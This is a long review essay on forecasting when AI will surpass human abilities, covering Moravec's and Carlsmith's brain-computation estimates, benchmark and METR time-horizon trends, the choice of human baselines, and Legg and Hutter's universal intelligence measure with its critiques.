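# Forecasting when AI surpasses humans: biological anchors and direct comparison with human abilities

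## What a forecast of AI surpassing humans must specify

A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass humans gives a date, usually with a range of uncertainty, for when machines will be able to do the mental work that people do. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since at least the 1980s, and officials, investors and the companies that build AI now use them to plan. The most common name for the forecast event is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work, though writers disagree about exactly how capable it must be. Another name, transformative AI, refers to AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Because AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, the two could arrive years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting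 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" with different consequences for strategy. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it.

### Quantity, threshold and trend

A forecaster needs a quantity to measure now and project forward, a threshold on the same scale that represents "human", and a trend that connects today's value to the threshold. The crossing date is the year in which the trend reaches the threshold. Parents use all three when they mark a child's height on a door frame and guess when she will be taller than her mother. The quantity is height in centimetres, the threshold is the mother's height, and the trend is the child's growth over the last few years.

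Most quantities in AI grow by multiplication, so the arithmetic uses logarithms. If the quantity stands at Q today, the threshold is T, and the quantity multiplies by g each year, then

years to the crossing date = log(T/Q) / log(g).

An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date less when the trend is steeper. Suppose the threshold is a thousand times today's value and the quantity quadruples every year, so the wait is about five years. If the forecaster has set the threshold too low by a factor of ten, correcting it adds about twenty months. If the quantity instead doubles every two years, the original wait is about twenty years and the same correction adds more than six years.

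Forecasters have specified the three parts in two main ways. AI Futures (2025), a group that models the pace of AI progress, describes one approach as extrapolating compute, with the brain as an anchor. It describes its own approach as extrapolating trends on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

### Projecting computation to a threshold from biology

In the older approach, the quantity is computation, or "compute", measured in FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.4. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Confusing the total with the rate can make a forecast badly wrong, since they are as different as the litres in a bathtub and the litres per minute flowing from the tap.

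Developers use computation at two stages, training and inference. During training, a model learns from data while the training procedure repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* likens training to a huge amount of trial and error. For example, a model learning to tell dogs from cats guesses at a million labelled photographs and changes its internal wiring after each one. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process. Inference means running the trained model on a new input. The distinction matters when comparing models with the brain, because the brain's processing speed corresponds to the work of running a model, while everything a brain processes as it grows up corresponds more closely to training.

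Raw FLOP counts leave out algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations, and forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes it as the computation available, adjusted for the ability to use it efficiently. For example, if a developer uses 100 times the training compute of the base year, and new algorithms need only a fifth of the operations for the same result, effective compute has risen 500-fold.

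The threshold in this approach is a biological anchor, a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to guess how much computation human-level AI needs. One such quantity is the brain's processing speed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known forecast of this kind, combined several. The trend comes from the price of chips, the money developers can spend and the efficiency of algorithms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these trends, says the approach is attractive because, if computation is the main bottleneck, a concrete measure in FLOP can stand in for a vague question about the future. The approach depends heavily on that condition. Karnofsky notes that training also takes researchers, experiments and some way of giving the model enormous numbers of attempts at the task, and a lack of any of these could delay progress even when computation is plentiful. Sarma and colleagues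 object that forecasters have assumed, but not demonstrated, that brain-equivalent computation leads to AGI.

### Projecting performance to a threshold from people

The newer approach starts from what AI systems do. The quantity is a score on a test or a set of tasks, and the trend is the improvement from one generation of models to the next. The threshold is a human baseline, which is how well a stated group of people did on the same test. To interpret the comparison, readers need to know who was tested and whether they worked under the same conditions as the AI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, therefore ask that people and AI systems get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.

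A forecast can also score AI by the length of task it completes instead of its percentage of right answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in time horizons must still decide what time horizon counts as human-level. If the time horizon doubled every six months, choosing a working year instead of a working week, a roughly fifty-fold difference, would delay the crossing date by almost three years.

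Some forecasts combine the two approaches. AI Futures still treats effective compute as a driver of progress, but it estimates how much of it AGI requires from performance on METR's tasks. It argues that by 2025 such results were better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The group concedes that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability.

| | Projecting computation | Projecting performance |
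|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations that train or run a model, often as effective compute | Test scores, or the length of task an AI completes |
| Threshold | A biological anchor, such as the brain's processing speed | A human baseline |
| Trend | Growth in chips, spending and algorithmic efficiency | Improvement across successive models on the same tasks |
| Main assumption | Enough computation brings the ability | The tasks represent the ability, and the trend continues |

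A single test covers only part of what people can do, so evaluators also draw up a capability profile, which reports a system's scores on several abilities separately. An AI's profile is typically more uneven than a person's, a trait researchers call jaggedness. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

A profile gives a separate crossing date for each ability. Getting a single date requires an aggregation rule, a formula that weights the abilities and combines them into one number. Rules differ mainly in compensation, the degree to which a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. A driving licence allows none, since a candidate who fails the road test does not get one even with a perfect theory paper, while a grade average allows a great deal. Suppose the median person scores 50 in both mathematics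 and memory, and an AI scores 95 in mathematics and 35 in memory. The AI's average is 65, which is above the human baseline, but a rule that uses its weaker ability gives 35, which is below it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines ten domains of ability into one percentage, whereas Burnell and colleagues keep ten faculties separate and check whether a system exceeds the human median in all of them.

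### Which humans

The word "human" in these forecasts can refer to different groups of people. The lowest bar is an ordinary adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would rate an AI by the percentage of the sample it outperforms. This sample still leaves out much of humanity. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. They want the reference to be the whole world population. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is −log(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly. In base ten, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

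An ordinary adult is a weak standard for specialised work. Most adults know no Finnish, so a program that knew hardly any could still beat the median adult at translating it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its "Competent" level begins at the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all of them. To earn a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, so a system that is superhuman at some tasks may still rank only as Competent.

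A still higher standard is the best expert in every field at once. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed the top human expert in essentially every cognitive task, and acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence. The last standard is humanity working together, which the same essay uses to define superintelligence. This is harder to surpass than each person individually, because groups can do things that no member could do alone, as when a large firm designs an airliner.

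Forecasters must also say how many tasks AI has to do as well as people. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) describes a machine that could replace every waiter except where a few diners prefer a human one. A definition that requires success in every job would exclude this machine, even though the exception makes almost no practical difference. The first machine to match people at every skill will also probably be far ahead of them in many, so much of what people expect from human-level AI, good or bad, could happen before any machine meets the definition.

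Using the same label does little to prevent such slippage. According to Sarma and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, has meant machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the surveys that AI Impacts describes, it means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### At what cost and how reliably

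That second definition includes a price, but many others do not. AI Impacts imagines an AI that costs ten billion dollars a year to do what a person does. It would have human-level ability but be too expensive to replace an office worker. Which definition to use depends on the question. Ability at any cost matters to someone worried about what a determined government or an uncontrolled system could do, while ability at human cost matters for wages and economic growth. Speed raises a similar problem, because a system that books a flight in one minute and one that takes six hours may score the same on a test of correctness.

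A forecast must state the success rate it requires of an AI system, or its threshold is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues define a reliable system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions for which its makers designed it. A success rate of 50 per cent would be intolerable in a pilot but may be quite acceptable in a program that drafts computer code, if a person can check each draft quickly and discard the bad ones. One success does not establish the rate, because generative AI systems can give very different results when someone repeats the same request.

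Tools also complicate the comparison, because examiners usually restrict what human candidates may bring, whereas developers release AI systems with search engines, calculators and other software. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system as people will use it, and accept the awkward result that a model seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

### Why planners need these details

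Different planners need different dates for when AI surpasses humans. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its use in widespread products, and its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A security agency has to plan around the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it, and some dangerous capabilities may come before AGI on any definition. A labour ministry has more time to watch employment and productivity figures. In general, policymakers who act too early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

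The choice of method affects how much warning a planner gets and how far to trust it. Computation suits long-range forecasts because an analyst can project chips and budgets before any machine is worth testing against people. Some policymakers also like it because inputs can be easier to observe than abilities, though developers often keep the figures private and the same amount of computation can produce systems of different ability. Performance is closer to what planners care about, but developers who aim at a particular test can raise the score faster than the underlying skill, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. A planner could set a similar trigger in FLOP, but a training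 run of that size would not show what the resulting system could do.

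## Dates from the brain's processing speed, 1988 to 2020

The earliest forecasts based on computation were estimates of when a computer would perform as many operations per second as the human brain. AI Futures says the pioneers of this method were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Moravec's version is the easiest to check because he published each step.

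In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a computer to see in three dimensions, but the machine was far too slow for the job. His adviser John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than faster computers. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), McCarthy wrote that the AI ideas of the day might fail even with a billion times more processing power, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Moravec set out to calculate how much power the job needed.

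### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec used the retina to estimate the brain's processing speed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised the estimate a decade later. The figures below come from the revised version, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers.

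He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and engineers had written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

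1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, then the whole brain is worth

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step was to find the year when this much computing power would be affordable. Moravec set the price at about $1,000, since he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the target. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings. Personal computers would reach the target around 2017 at the late-1990s pace of one doubling per year, or around 2027 at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months.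 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

The first step in this biological estimate compares a machine's ability with a person's. A vision program needed 100 instructions to do one of the retina's jobs, and choosing a different ability would have given a very different conversion rate between brains and computers. Moravec knew this, and wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The comparisons for arithmetic and perception differ by a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings. He based his estimate on perception, which he thought the nervous system does extremely efficiently.

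Even within vision, the answer depends on how much of the retina's work the program has to reproduce. In a 2020 review of the evidence, Joseph Carlsmith pointed out that the retina detects edges and motion but also does other things, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output signals more fully need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, was very uncertain about these numbers and suspected that such networks use more computation than the job requires.

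The step from retina to brain is also shaky. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is specialised and flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That would put the brain at 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second, below Moravec's figure, though Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure was too low. His separate estimate from signals between groups of neurons came to 10^16. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and might be more or less efficient than average, and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer equivalents for it. He maintained that volume was a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one.

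Moravec thought that chess supported his result. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third would have sounded plausible too.

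### How the dates moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his estimates had changed over thirty years. The requirement rose tenfold with each revision.

| Year of estimate | Method | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits | 10^12 | About ten years, given a project on the scale of the Apollo programme |
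| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | Supercomputers by 2010, personal computers by about 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | Personal computers by about 2030 |

The date for personal computers stayed near 2030 even though the requirement had grown tenfold, because new data showed computing costs falling faster than he had thought in 1988.

Moravec's 1988 and 1999 forecasts were for different events, although AI Futures describes both as predictions of AGI, in 2010 and 2040 respectively. In 1988 he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's raw speed before 2010 if costs kept falling at the same rate. In *Rise of the Robots*, in 1999, he gave 2040 as the date for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". He had already predicted reasoning robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040 in his 1991 essay,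 so his forecast for the complete machine had changed little.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and AI Futures notes that he has kept to that year since. Legg has given a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2001. In late 2009 he expected it between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 2018 to 2036, according to the blogger Al Fin (2009) in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. Legg began by assuming that computers capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would be commonplace by 2020. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took the same approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He considered the brain's processing power, the growth of hardware and ways of creating the software, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

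### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough study of the brain's processing speed came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating that speed.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He then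 allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" to fire, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. Learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would add to the total, but he judged that they would probably not make up most of it.

Moravec's functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scales up the computing power required to cover the whole brain. Carlsmith found that the scaling factor could range from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, and the neural network figures give 10^16 to 10^20.

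Carlsmith used the limit method to look for an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's energy supply limits how fast it can erase bits. He only briefly discussed the communication method, which uses the rate at which information travels around the brain.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that matching it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 per cent. He compared this method to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many are enough, although a better design might need far fewer. He also warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

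The ends of his range, 10^13 and 10^17, are about 13 doublings apart. That difference moves the forecast date by about 13 years if affordable computing power doubles every year, and by about 27 if it doubles every two years.

### Enough hardware and a working system

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, and training one takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A forecast based on processing speed therefore gives the date when someone could run a human-level system if they already had one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation training would take.

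Moravec imagined that factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every robot. Companies now do something similar when they train a model once and run many copies. But his date was for the $1,000 computer that would run the finished program. A thousandfold increase is ten more doublings, so accounting for training could add a decade to his date unless developers were willing to pay much more for the training computer.

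Training also requires a learning algorithm that works, and faster chips do not provide one. Moravec nevertheless argued that a lack of computing power had held AI back. From 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. When researchers got more computing power, programs began to read text and recognise speech. The economist Robin Hanson replied that researchers in fields such as speech and chess already expected speed to matter. Other researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and he saw no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow processor speed.

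Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers achieve human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten were fired and those ten were given supercomputers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He had conceded that discoveries require people and experiments as well as computing power, but he still expected engineers to find the algorithms, because evolution had produced intelligence in, by his estimate, at most 10^18 survival experiments.

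Operations per second are an incomplete measure even of hardware. A computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

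### How the old dates look now

Moravec forecast hardware progress well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, meeting his 1988 target six years early. By 2020 a V100 graphics processor could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly his 1998 figure for the brain, though it cost about $10,000, ten times his target price. Neither advance was followed by human-level AI, which is strong evidence that matching the brain's speed is not sufficient.

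The dates for AI itself are harder to judge, since neither 2028 nor 2029 has arrived. AI Futures nevertheless says that the method has "a surprisingly good track record", because the predictions hold up well against what other people would probably have said at the time. This has some support, since Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at a timeline of a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. But AI Futures is comparing old forecasts with today's expectations, which vary a great deal. It cites an aggregate of prediction markets that gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

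A date can also turn out right when the reasoning behind it was wrong. Legg was too optimistic about hardware. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4×10^17 FLOP/s, less than half the speed he had expected to be commonplace. Moravec underestimated spending. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, but by 2020 training a leading system could cost $100 million. If a forecast underestimates both the computation needed and what people will pay for it, the two errors can cancel out.

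Moravec was also wrong about the path to human-level AI. He expected robots to acquire the skills of animals first and human reasoning last, with machines that could cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. No such robot was on sale in 2010. Language models have since become good at reasoning by learning mostly from text, without first learning physical skills such as cooking.

The agreement between Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two are not independent. According to JD Supra's *Shane Legg's Vision*, Legg arrived at 2028 under the influence of Kurzweil's 1999 book. In a recent interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave even odds that an agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform by that date. He expects AI that covers the whole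 range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years later.

The record also looks better if it starts in 1988. In the 1970s, Moravec's essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines could reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He made that date conditional on a huge effort to build the hardware, but that effort never came. His later forecasts relied on the ordinary growth of the computer industry, which was much easier to predict than government decisions.

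## Early doubts about a single human level, 2007 to 2019

Moravec found computers far ahead of people at arithmetic and far behind them at perception. This is hard to reconcile with forecasts like his, which treat "human level" as a single point that machines will reach on some date. Between 2007 and 2019, several researchers and writers asked what "human level" could mean for machines with such uneven abilities.

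### The last skill to catch up

Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, considered what happens if each of a machine's skills improves at its own pace. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person in every skill, a machine becomes human-level only when its slowest-improving skill reaches that standard, and by then its other skills have had years to improve further. Grace gave the example of arithmetic, at which any human-level AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people. Most people would therefore call the first machine to meet the definition extremely superhuman, although the term suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms.

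Suppose an AI first matches a person's speed at translation in 2020, at writing software in 2026 and at running a laboratory in 2035, and that its speed at each job doubles every year. In 2035, when it first matches people at all three, it writes software about 500 times as fast as a person (2^9) and translates about 33,000 times as fast (2^15). In general, if performance at a skill grows by a factor of g each year and reached the human level n years before the last skill did, it is g^n times the human level when the last skill reaches it.

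The lead is this large only if skills keep improving after they pass the human baseline. Some cannot, such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, and developers may stop working on a skill once it is good enough to sell. The lead would also be small if all the skills reached the human baseline within a few months of each other.

Luke Muehlhauser made the same argument about jobs in a 2016 review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. He proposed defining high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do 95 per cent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do them. The machine may have up to six months of training for each job and may cost up to 10,000 times as much as the person. He wrote that, whatever percentage a forecaster chooses, the machine will probably be vastly superhuman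 at many or most other occupations by the time it matches people in the last one required. He expected AI to "woosh" past most such milestones, unless the skills that help AI improve itself were the last to reach human level.

Muehlhauser also sketched other versions of the definition. Someone interested in the job market might ask when machines could replace the median worker in 70 per cent of occupations for the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when machines could match a 90th-percentile worker, at any cost, in only a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. Few published forecasts were this specific, so he found it hard to combine them. He gave a 70 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive between 10 and 120 years from then.

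### Competitive with a person

A looser standard would count a machine as human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and lacks others. AI Impacts, the research project Grace wrote for, rejected this standard as too hard to define. If the test were what a buyer will pay, a microscope might count as superhuman, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker. But a microscope lacks the traits that make people care about human-level AI, such as the ability to pursue goals or a tendency to put people out of work.

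The strict standard has a problem too, because machines could take every job in the economy before any of them counted as human-level. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Under the strict standard, this AI is not human-level because its haircuts are worse. In the terms used earlier, the standard allows no compensation between skills, while the market allows a great deal, since a low price can make up for a worse haircut.

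Forecasters often merge the date when machines reach human-level ability at any cost with the date when they reach it at human cost. Grace noted that the first could plausibly come years before the second. A machine at Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times human cost would take about 13 years to reach human cost if running costs halved every year, or four years if they fell tenfold every year. AI Impacts saw some reason to expect a short wait, because few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person. It put little trust in this inference, since an early human-level system might be unusually expensive or slow.

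### One score for every environment

Shane Legg, whose forecast of 2028 appears above, had already tried to put all agents on one scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

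Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or puzzle, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
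- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

In one of their example environments, someone tosses two coins and the player earns a reward for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one, but a good agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

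Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit in its program. The weight is 1/1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit program and about one in a million for one with a 20-bit program. A perfect result in the 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as perfect results in 1,024 different 20-bit environments.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights depend on complexity rather than difficulty, since a very complicated environment can be easy if it gives the full reward whatever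 the agent does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does badly in nearly every environment except one fairly complex one, where it does extremely well. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

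The formula cannot be used to predict when AI will surpass humans, because no program can calculate K exactly and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

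### How weights can decide the ranking

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a translator between them. Legg and Hutter accepted that a switch could still change which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

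Eight years later Hutter and a colleague proved that the effect can be enormous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. Imagine an environment that pays nothing for ever if an agent begins with AIXI's first action, and pays the full reward for ever if it begins with any other. Now choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI's score becomes

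0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (its score under the old weights),

which is at most 0.001. An agent that begins with any other action scores at least 0.999, even if it acts at random from then on.

A similar construction can raise the score of any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing. The new reference machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally until an agent acts and then permanently withholds all reward. The machine's designer can therefore bring the score for doing nothing as close to the maximum as they like.

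A few extra bits can be enough to change the weights greatly. In the AIXI example, all the other environments keep a thousandth of their old weight, which is equivalent to making each of their programs about ten bits longer, a small difference in complexity.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a researcher would be unlikely to choose one by accident. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, but his calculation had no solution. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

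The choice of weights can also decide a comparison on an ordinary list of tests. If one system is better at chess and another is better at everything else, enough weight on chess puts the first system ahead. A ranking holds under every set of weights only if one system is at least as good as the other on every test. Leike and Hutter proved that this condition cannot rank one agent above another when the tests include every environment a computer can simulate, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes a rival for acting differently. A machine that was never worse than a person in any of these environments could not be better in any of them. "At least as good as a person at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited list of tasks, which someone has to choose.

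### Whether intelligence has a single scale

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in *The Technium*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from human minds but are not superior to them. He also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each task worse than a machine specialised for it.

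Kelly said that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but that its performance was not. When he asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so exponential growth in computing adds levels at a steady pace. Kelly wrote before METR introduced its time horizon, which lets forecasters check how fast performance grows on one kind of task without first defining intelligence.

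Among humans, at least, those who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on seemingly unrelated ones, as the psychologist Charles Spearman found early in the twentieth century. Psychologists call the common factor g, for general intelligence. They can therefore learn a good deal about a person from one number, even though, as Legg and Hutter point out, g is compatible with intelligence having several dimensions.

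The correlation among people's cognitive abilities may not extend to machines. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compared general intelligence (g) with physical fitness. He expected people's results in running, swimming and throwing to correlate, but that would not make a fit person able to do every possible physical task. With machines, even the correlation can fail. A motorcycle is faster than any runner but cannot swim, so its speed does not predict its other abilities.

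A better reply to Kelly is that AI can matter without surpassing people at everything. Kelly notes that two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Machines have still taken over much of the world's heavy work. Similarly, a system that surpassed people at computer security, negotiation and AI research could be dangerous even if it wrote music badly. The argument from trade-offs is also mistaken in comparing general AI with specialized programs rather than with people. A general system could lose to the best chess program at chess and the best translation program at translation but still beat people at both.

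### Measuring how fast a system learns

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought comparisons of skill missed what makes people intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

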